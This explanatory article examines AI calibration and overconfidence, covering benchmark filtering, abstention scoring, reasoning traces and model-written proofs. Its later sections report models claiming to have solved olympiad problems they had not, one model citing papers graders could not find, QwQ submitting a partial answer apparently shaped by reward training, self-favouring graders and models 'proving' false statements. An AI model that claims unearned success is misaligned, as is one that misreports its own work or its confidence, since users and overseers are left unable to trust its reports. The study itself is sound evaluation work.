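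The effect should be weaker for later models, because a failure by GPT-4o or o1 is less predictive of whether a more capable model will fail. Suppose a newer model answers the same 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and also gets 800 right, made up of 680 that the older model got right and 120 of the 200 that it got wrong. On an exam made of those 200, the newer model would score 60% and look 20 points overconfident, while the older model would look 80 points overconfident. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the newer model would score 80% and look perfectly calibrated.

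The top entries' errors of 20% and 39% may therefore include some effect of the original filter, but much less than the first models' errors did. Later changes to the questions could make that effect larger again. The exam's creators maintain an updated version, HLE-Rolling, and they replaced some easy questions with harder ones, according to the leaderboard's September 2026 notice. If "easy" means that current models answer them correctly, those models will look more overconfident on the new version than on the old one.

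### Wrong answers in the key

Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to keep those with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter would keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share would rise from 5% of submissions to 21% of the exam.

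The exam's organizers had experts audit samples of the questions and let the original contributors reply. The organizers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set and about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single expert's disagreement counts. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

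Wrong answer keys can't explain the high calibration errors of the first models. Even if every disputed key were wrong and o1 had given the correct answer each time, its accuracy would have risen by only about 15 points, to 23%. Its average confidence was 93%, so it would still have been 70 points overconfident. The same correction could remove most of the error for a 2026 model with a calibration error of 20%.

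Zhai and colleagues compared seven newer models' results on the text-only questions in the original exam and in their corrected version. With the corrections, accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points and calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, and its calibration error fell from 45% to 36%. The two changes are about the same size, as one would expect if the models' confidence stayed about the same while their accuracy rose.

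The change was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer the researchers had revised. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. One revised question asks how often a target model accepts text proposed by a draft model when the two are the same model. The original answer was "less than always", because of small numerical differences between computer operations, but in theory the answer is "always". Under the original key, a model that answered "always" with 95% confidence would have counted as badly overconfident.

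All seven models remained overconfident on the corrected exam, with errors of 32% to 63%. Some of this error may come from incorrect answer keys, because the figures still include questions whose validity the researchers couldn't settle.

The corrections may be slightly biased in favour of the models. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each question eight times and looked closely at cases where the models strongly disagreed with the answer key. This is a sensible way to find errors in the key, but it is less likely to find errors that the models share. Human experts made the final decisions.

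The audit also found that many of the exam's official solutions are unsound. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the first check unchanged, 59.6% had a valid answer, but 65.9% had an invalid solution. These shares add up to 125.5%, so at least 25.5% of the questions had a valid answer with a solution that doesn't support it. These solutions don't affect the models' scores, because the exam compares only final answers.

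### A test that scores abstention

*Humanity's Last Exam* asks for an answer and a percentage even when the model has no idea. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, instead lets a model decline. At its launch, the test's main score was:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100. It uses the threshold penalty described earlier with t set at 0.5, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident.

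The model in the earlier example got 60 of 80 answers right at 95% confidence and 10 of 20 at 60%. If it answers everything, its index is 70 − 30 = 40. If it abstains on the 20 questions it answered at 60% confidence, its index is still 60 − 20 = 40, because it loses 10 right answers and avoids 10 wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. It is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are wrong. When the example model answers every question, it gets 30 wrong and declines none, so its hallucination rate is 100%. When it declines the 20 doubtful questions, it gets 20 wrong, and the rate falls to 20 out of 40, or 50%.

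The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other five wrong has a rate of 100%. A model that answers 10 correctly, gets nine wrong and declines 81 has a rate of only 10%, although almost half of its answers are wrong. Readers therefore also need the counts of right and wrong answers to judge how far to trust the answers a model gives.

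## Whether longer reasoning makes confidence more accurate

Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, but on *Humanity's Last Exam* o1 averaged 93% confidence and o3 averaged 55%. Long reasoning alone therefore doesn't determine how confident a model sounds. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same model, varied how long a model reasons, and edited its reasoning traces.

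### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for short facts, and the other four contain multiple-choice questions on mathematics and other subjects.

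The prompt told each model to reason its way to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer, and then choose one of ten grades, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). Some reasoning models usually skipped the assessment, so the researchers inserted the opening words of one into their reasoning traces so that they would write it.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full results show one more exception, an ECE of 0.105 against 0.094 on a set of mathematics questions, so the count should be 32. The main tables also give identical figures for two reasoning models, presumably because of a copying error, so the six comparisons for one of them are unreliable. The overall pattern holds despite both problems.

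Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain why reasoning models are better calibrated. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen and its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5, both answered about 72% of questions correctly, but R1-Distill-Qwen's expected calibration error was 0.042 and Qwen2.5's was 0.129. Qwen2.5 chose one of the two highest confidence grades for more than 80% of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, though it seldom chose a grade below 50%.

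The result also depends on how the models report their confidence. When they wrote a probability instead of choosing a grade, three of the four reasoning models tested had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than their non-reasoning counterparts on NonambigQA. All four still had a higher AUROC on both factual datasets, so reasoning helped them assign higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones, even where it didn't improve the calibration of their probabilities.

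### Cutting and editing the trace

To find out when the improvement arises, Yoon and colleagues cut off the traces at every 10% of their length, from 0% to 100%, and collected an answer and a confidence grade at each point. They used the factual questions because accuracy on these changed little as the trace went on. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved steadily over the trace. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

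In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It answered "Cleisthenes" at every stopping point, but its confidence rose when the trace added a supporting fact, fell when it raised Pericles as a possibility, and rose again when it ruled him out.

The researchers then removed one component at a time from this model's traces and asked it to answer again. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

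| Trace the model received | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the reasoning trace kept only the argument for the final answer, expected calibration error (ECE) was about as high as with no trace, while accuracy hardly changed. Yoon and colleagues conclude that calibration improves because the model explores alternatives and backtracks, and that reflecting on its own confidence adds little.

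However, in the paper's example, straightening the trace removed every hedge as well as the alternatives, and made the trace much shorter. Removing hedges alone more than doubled the ECE, so the missing hedges may account for part of the larger effect of straightening.

Two further tests support their explanation. Three ordinary models became better calibrated on both factual sets when the prompt included three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces as examples. For one of them, GLM-4, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But adding "Wait" to the end of a finished trace, which makes a reasoning model continue, did not reliably improve calibration, so the benefit seems to depend on what the model does with the extra text.

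### More effort and a second look

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked whether reasoning models are well calibrated, whether deeper reasoning improves calibration, and whether models can improve their confidence estimates by reviewing their own reasoning traces. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five sets of questions, and the models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

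All four reasoning models that Mei and colleagues tested were overconfident, often reporting more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Their calibration was good on question sets where they got over 90% right and poor on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions where none reached 40%. This finding is compatible with Yoon's because the study included no ordinary models, and a reasoning model can be overconfident but still better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart.

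The paper varied reasoning depth only for Claude and o3-mini, because the other two models didn't offer enough control over it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose by more. On average over the five question sets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the paper's abstract says it makes models more overconfident.

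The abstract's claim draws partly on questions that the models got wrong at every depth. On such questions the ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But as with the filter behind *Humanity's Last Exam*, selecting wrong answers can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If more reasoning raised such a model's accuracy and confidence from 60% to 80%, its confidence in the answers it still got wrong would also rise by 20 points. The SimpleQA result is better evidence that longer reasoning harms calibration because it includes right answers as well as wrong ones.

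For the review, a model received an earlier reasoning trace in a new session and stated its confidence in the answer without changing the answer. One prompt was neutral, a second told the model to look for flaws, and a third did the same but left out the earlier confidence figure. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, especially when told to look for flaws. In one example, a model had answered with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year was 1969. On review, the model identified its reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

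Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. On one chemistry question, it had argued that the reaction preserves the number of double bonds, so the product's name must keep "hexahydro", but the answer key has "tetrahydro". Claude endorsed its argument under all three prompts and raised its confidence from 90% to 95%.

### Factual questions and fewer refusals

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of making a reasoning model. Developers can train an ordinary model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces, and can then add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics. The table gives the ECE of verbalized confidence for the larger models in the study.

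| Model | Competition mathematics | GPQA | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (imitation) | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| Skywork-32B (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.299 |

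On mathematics and science, each stage of training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE). Much of the drop, but not all, came from higher accuracy. Skywork had a lower ECE than R1-Distill-Qwen even though it solved fewer of the competition problems (51% versus 66%).

On SimpleQA and FreshQA, two tests of factual knowledge, imitation made the 32-billion-parameter model's calibration worse, and reinforcement learning brought it back to about where it started. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning models stayed worse calibrated than their ordinary counterpart. Only DeepSeek-R1 clearly improved on both tests.

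The reasoning models also declined far fewer questions. Across the two factual sets, the ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B, left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the reasoning models R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork left 76 and 63. When the reasoning models answered questions that Qwen2.5-32B declined, they were right only 3% to 4% of the time, with average confidence of roughly 70%.

Zeng and colleagues calculated the ECE only on attempted questions, so the extra errors count against the reasoning models. But the distilled 32B model also had a higher ECE, 0.640 against 0.591, on the questions that all three models attempted.

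### Higher confidence in the same answer

A model may become more confident after reasoning even if it keeps its original answer. Fu, Conde and colleagues tested this in *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), measuring confidence by token probabilities rather than written percentages. They gave MMLU questions to seven ordinary models, including GPT-4o. One prompt asked for the letter alone, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first.

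Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Right answers started with higher probabilities, so they had less room to rise, which may explain some of the difference.

With reasoning, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose in five models and fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same answer with and without reasoning, so that accuracy was the same under both prompts. On these questions, the ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for LLaMA3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

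Explaining an answer can raise a model's confidence even when the explanation contradicts the answer. One question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model explained that all four are symptoms, but still chose the correct option, a slow heartbeat. Its probability for that answer was about 10 percentage points higher than when it gave no explanation.

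### Agreement between repeated answers

Asking a model the same question again provides evidence beyond a single reasoning trace. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. They compared verbalized confidence, agreement between samples, and an equal mix of the two.

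Suppose a model answers "12" twice, with 90% and 80% confidence. Its average confidence is 0.85 and its agreement is 1, so the combined score is 0.925. If the second answer is "15" instead, the method picks one of the two at random. If it picks "12", which had 90% confidence, agreement is 0.5 and the combined score is 0.70. The table gives the average AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
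|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score performs better with two samples than either signal alone does with eight. Using fewer samples saves computation, because a reasoning model must generate another long trace for each one. The two signals work well together because they rank answers quite differently when there are few samples. As the number of samples grows, their rankings become more alike and combining them helps less.

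The 0.129 gain in mathematics AUROC from using two combined samples instead of a single confidence report depends heavily on one small test. On its 60 competition problems, AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895. On the other two mathematics tasks, each with more than 1,300 questions, it rose by 0.068 and 0.090. The combined score ranks answers but is not a probability, so it would need recalibration before anyone could read 0.925 as a 92.5% chance of being right.

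Del and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b and found that, for the same amount of generated text, agreement among samples distinguished right from wrong answers less well at high effort. During a long trace, the model may already have considered and rejected alternatives that would otherwise have appeared in other samples, so agreement among those samples would add less information.

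### Why the results differ

The studies by Yoon and Zeng seem to conflict on factual questions. Both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the same Skywork model with Qwen2.5-32B, so model size can't be the reason, but their questions differed greatly in difficulty. These models got about 70% to 75% right on TriviaQA and about half on NonambigQA, but only 5% to 7% on SimpleQA. As Mei and colleagues note, SimpleQA's creators kept only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once, a filter like the one used for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Yoon's main results also come from named grades, while Zeng's models wrote percentages, the format in which much of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE disappeared. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between ordinary and reasoning models on short factual questions, so which kind is better calibrated on them may depend on details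 such as question difficulty and confidence format.

Some disagreements come from the measure. On FreshQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-32B but a better AUROC, 0.769 against 0.732.

Larger models seem to benefit more from reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. In Zeng's study, the clearest gains on factual questions came from DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model tested. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained differently from the smaller models, so size may not be the only cause.

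On Zeng's science questions, longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower confidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the same link between length and confidence on tasks with several correct solutions. Hard questions lead to long traces, so these results don't mean that making a model reason longer would lower its confidence. The link between length and accuracy also doesn't require training in reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that output length separated right from wrong answers on a mathematics test about as well in ordinary models (average AUROC 0.878) as in reasoning models (0.872).

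Comparing a model's confidence before and after reasoning avoids the differences between models. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), which tested nine models on 100 questions, confidence stated after reasoning usually followed accuracy more closely than confidence stated before. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) often, but not always, found the same improvement for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On logic problems, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE from 0.341 to 0.472 and lowered its AUROC from 0.767 to 0.695. Reasoning can therefore make confidence less accurate even on problems that require reasoning, not only on factual recall.

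### How the same trace can help or harm

A trace improves confidence when it contains a real check, meaning a step that would probably have turned out differently if the answer were wrong. Suppose a model's first answer has a 60% chance of being right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It then applies a check that 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers pass. If the answer passes, the odds become:

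1.5 × 0.95/0.30 = 4.75

This is a probability of about 83%. If the answer fails, the odds are 1.5 × 0.05/0.70 ≈ 0.11, a probability of about 10%. The model should end up more confident if the answer passes and much less confident if it fails.

If the model only restates its reasons, right and wrong answers pass this "check" equally often, so the odds should stay at 1.5 to 1. If the model still raises its confidence as it would after a real check, it will report 83% for answers that are right 60% of the time.

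Suppose a model reduces 16/65 to 1/5 by striking out the sixes. If it keeps reasoning, it might explain that the same digit appears above and below the line and therefore cancels, which would support 1/5 without testing it. It might instead multiply 1/5 by 65, get 13 rather than 16, and discover the mistake.

A model computes each token from the text so far, including its own reasoning, so an argument for option B, even a restated one, makes "B" more probable whether or not the argument is sound. Fu and colleagues suggest this as the likely cause of the rise they measured, and compare it to a finding about people, "explaining is believing". *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis for written confidence, that longer reasoning makes a model's text more consistent with itself and the model then reports more confidence.

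This account fits the finding that R1-Distill-Qwen became overconfident when the alternatives were removed from its traces, since the model then read a one-sided case for its answer. It also fits the mixed results of self-review. Rereading a trace lowers confidence only if the model finds the flaw, and Claude found no flaw in its chemistry argument. A fresh attempt at the question has the advantage of starting without the first argument, but the model may still have the same misconception.

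## Mathematical proofs that models claimed to have found

When a problem states its conclusion and asks for a proof, a model can't earn credit by guessing the answer. It has to supply the steps, and if it presents them as a proof, it is expressing confidence that they are valid. Human graders can check the steps to see whether that confidence is justified.

### The 2025 olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives top high-school students six problems that require proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 problems. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested couldn't have seen the problems in training. Each model attempted each problem four times, for a total of 264 attempts. The prompt asked for every step and warned that stating the result was not enough.

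The four graders had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two graders independently marked each solution out of 7 points, so a full set of six solutions could earn 42. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8.0 and 10.3. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions received full marks.

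The models nevertheless almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whether or not they had, so a reader can learn almost nothing from the claim. The notable exceptions were two attempts at problem 2, in which o3 admitted that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. Petrov and colleagues didn't ask the models for percentages, so their results don't include a calibration error. They say that human contestants typically know whether they have solved a problem, but they didn't measure this.

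The graders recorded the first error in each failed solution, which was most often flawed logic. Other solutions relied on an unproven assumption or followed a hopeless strategy. Most models calculated well, but the original DeepSeek-R1 made more calculation mistakes and once rejected a correct case because it got a sum wrong.

Some errors came with extra signs of certainty. o3-mini often called essential steps "trivial" instead of proving them. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited papers and theorems that the graders couldn't find.

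QwQ derived that the answer to problem 5 was all even numbers but submitted only the number 2. Its output gave two reasons: the problem required a boxed answer, though it hadn't asked for one, and the minimal solution was typically expected. Petrov and colleagues attribute this behavior to reinforcement learning that extracts its reward from a clearly marked final answer.

### A proof from a single example

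Problem 2 concerns a polynomial P(x) of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial aₖxᵏ + … + a₁x + a₀ that divides P(x) has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Contestants must prove that P(x) has a nonreal root.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tried to prove this by contradiction. It assumed that all the roots were real, then chose "specific real roots" for P(x): 1, 2, 3, …, n. With these roots, the product (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) divides P(x) and has no zero coefficients. For k = 2, the product is x² − 3x + 2. This contradicts the condition on divisors, so the model concluded, "Hence, our assumption that P(x) has only real roots must be false."

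The conclusion doesn't follow, because the problem is about every polynomial that meets the conditions, and the model ruled out only one, whose roots it had chosen itself. With other roots, a coefficient can be zero. For example, (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1 has no x term.

A valid argument must work for any real roots, and for n = 3 and k = 2 it is short. Call the roots r, s and t, none of which is zero because the constant term isn't zero. The divisor (x − r)(x − s) equals x² − (r + s)x + rs, which has a zero coefficient only if s = −r. Likewise, (x − r)(x − t) has one only if t = −r. Since P(x) has no repeated roots, s and t can't both equal −r, so at least one of these divisors has no zero coefficients.

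The failed proof does not hedge at the faulty step. It uses "contradiction", "hence", "must be false" and "therefore", as a sound proof would. The model's four attempts at this problem averaged 0.0 points out of 7. The problem guarantees that the proof's conclusion is true, so a grader who checked only the conclusion would have accepted the proof.

### Newer scores and automatic graders

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a testing platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, GPT-5.4 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. Six problems are too few to rank similar models reliably, but they are enough to show that the best models have improved a lot since 2025.

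If a model solves 98% of olympiad problems and claims success on every one, 98% of its claims will be correct. Scores that high therefore can't show whether the model would recognize its own failures. Having models grade proofs is one way to test this.

In 2025, Petrov and colleagues had three models grade solutions, giving each model the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of grading. The table shows the points out of 42 that people and models awarded to some of the same solutions.

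| Solutions by | Human graders | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as people did, and gave its highest score to QwQ, one of the weakest models. It was generous to nearly everyone, so its high marks for itself don't show a special bias towards its own work. o4-mini was the most accurate grader, but it overrated solutions from OpenAI's models by about 8.5 points on average and the others by about 2.8.

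Automatic grading had improved greatly by 2026. On the 2026 USAMO, *Beyond Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.4's grades for three models, including itself, were within a point of the human grades on a 100-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave itself 85.7%, while the human grade was 74.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself 58.9%, while the human grade was 47.0%. People reviewed the solutions after the models had graded them, which may have pulled the human grades towards the automatic ones.

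A model can judge a proof correctly for bad reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify their judgment in detail.

### Right answers with invalid solutions

Many olympiad problems ask for a number or a formula as well as a proof, so researchers can count how often a right answer comes with a valid solution. For *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), human evaluators examined models' solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was correct in 12.5% of cases for o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and 0% for o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0.

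The percentages for o1 and o3-mini equal one in eight and one in seven, so they may rest on very few solutions. The kinds of error are still informative. Solutions that included a final answer more often relied on trial and error or generalized from an example. Both are reasonable ways to find an answer, since a pattern that holds for several small cases often holds in general, but neither proves that the answer is correct.

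*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) checked models' solutions to inequality problems for four kinds of faulty step. On average across models, 85.0% of solutions failed the check for logical gaps, 59.7% failed the one for generalizing from simple cases, and 6.8% failed the one for miscalculation. Larger models got more answers right, but the share of solutions with both a right answer and valid steps didn't rise as reliably with size.

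Models also give flawed reasoning for right answers on easier tasks. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* tested three small models and found that, on average, 55% of their right answers to simple mathematics problems had flawed reasoning, as did 68% of their right answers to questions that require combining facts. These figures aren't comparable with the olympiad results, because the two studies used different standards for a flaw. The model with the highest rate of flawed reasoning among its right answers was a relatively strong one, perhaps because its longer traces left more room for error.

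Calibration scores based on final answers alone leave this problem out. Let c be a model's average confidence, a the share of its answers that are right, and v the share of those right answers that have valid steps. The ordinary signed gap is c − a. If a reader takes the confidence as covering the whole solution, the gap is:

c − av = (c − a) + a(1 − v)

The usual score omits the second term. If a model is 80% confident and gets 80% of its answers right, the ordinary gap between its confidence and accuracy is zero. If only half of those right answers have valid steps, the model is 40 points overconfident about its solutions. If only 14.3% do, as for o3-mini on the olympiad problems, it is about 69 points overconfident. Recalibrating against an answer key can't correct this, because every right answer counts as a success even when its steps are invalid.

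Discrimination also falls when solutions are graded on their reasoning as well as their answers. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to its 80 right answers and 20% to its 20 wrong ones. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 1. If 40 of the right answers have invalid steps, its AUROC for separating fully correct solutions from all the others is only 0.67, because the model gives the 40 valid and 40 invalid solutions the same confidence.

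### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the best-known proof assistant, the author writes a precise statement and then a proof. A small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. Calling a step obvious in a comment has no effect, so validity in Lean is a question of fact, as Peirce held.

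Lean would have rejected the failed proof of problem 2 at the step that chooses the roots. In a formal version, P(x) stands for an arbitrary polynomial that meets the conditions. Replacing it with (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n) would require a proof that the two are equal, and no such proof exists.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from its Astra model, all with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the keyword an author may write in place of a step they can't prove. When Lean finds a "sorry", it continues checking the rest of the proof but marks the result as incomplete.

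A formal checker's rejection is weaker evidence that a proof is wrong than its acceptance is that a proof is right. Petrov and colleagues point out that a minor slip can make a checker reject an otherwise valid proof. Research mathematics is also hard to formalize. GPT-5.5 produced accepted Lean proofs for only seven (17%) of the 41 statements that MathArena took from recent research papers. Some of the statements would have needed thousands of lines of code.

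Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalizes problem 2 but leaves out the words "divides P(x)". The condition then requires that any k + 1 real numbers include a zero. That is false, since the numbers could all be ones, and anything follows from a false assumption. Lean would therefore accept a very short proof that P(x) has a nonreal root. Every step would be valid, but the proof wouldn't solve the original problem.

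People therefore still have to read the statements. For MathArena's research problems, a language model translated each statement into Lean and a human expert checked the translation. A second program then checked that the submitted proof hadn't exploited Lean's syntax to change the statement's meaning. Lean's own public leaderboard works similarly, with careful review of new problems and automatic checking of solutions.

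### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026. They form 372 families of related results and cover fields from number theory to statistical physics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

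Unlike the ten results in August, only some of these came with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had them. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

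The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, relaying a report by Retraction Watch, says the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the actual error rate could be higher or lower, because nobody could have checked all the others in a day and some of the revisions only clarified hypotheses or updated a citation. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have not been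 formalized, which are the majority.

OpenAI's warning covers the unformalized results as a group, so it doesn't help a reader find the faulty ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a formal proof. He would have to read the arguments in the rest to check them.

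Asking another model isn't yet a substitute for checking the proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. The model called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination" and said nobody should cite it without a complete expert audit. Until someone identifies a faulty step, this verdict is also only expressed confidence and has no more authority than the claim in the manuscript.

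Formalization can be quick once a model has found a proof. According to OpenAI figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the solution the company announced in September to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours to develop and 17 hours to formalize and verify. Even after verification, mathematicians must judge whether the formal statement matches the problem and whether the result is new.

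### Whether newer models admit failure

OpenAI has cited its experimental model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign of progress. The model gave no answer to the sixth and last problem, and two members of the team discussed in an interview with Scientific American why this was a step towards solving hallucination. Giving no answer was better than giving a false proof, but this is only one problem, and the account comes from the company that built the model.

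In BrokenArXiv, a more systematic test, MathArena takes 87 results from the summaries of recent papers, makes each one false, for example by reversing an implication, and asks a model to prove it. The model passes if it recognizes that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. Another model checks only whether the reply claims to prove the statement, which is much easier than judging a proof.

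GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the statements, GPT-5.4 on 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. The two GPT models scored only three points apart on the 2026 USAMO, so the ability to write proofs and the tendency to admit failure can improve separately. *BrokenMath*, an earlier test from INSAIT, used 504 false theorems based on competition problems and also found that models often claimed to prove them.

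Asking a model to prove a statement implies that the statement is true, so the test partly measures whether a model will contradict its user. The test also contains only false statements, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. GPT-5.5 probably didn't pass by refusing everything, since it also had the best score, 74.1%, on MathArena's research questions with definite answers.

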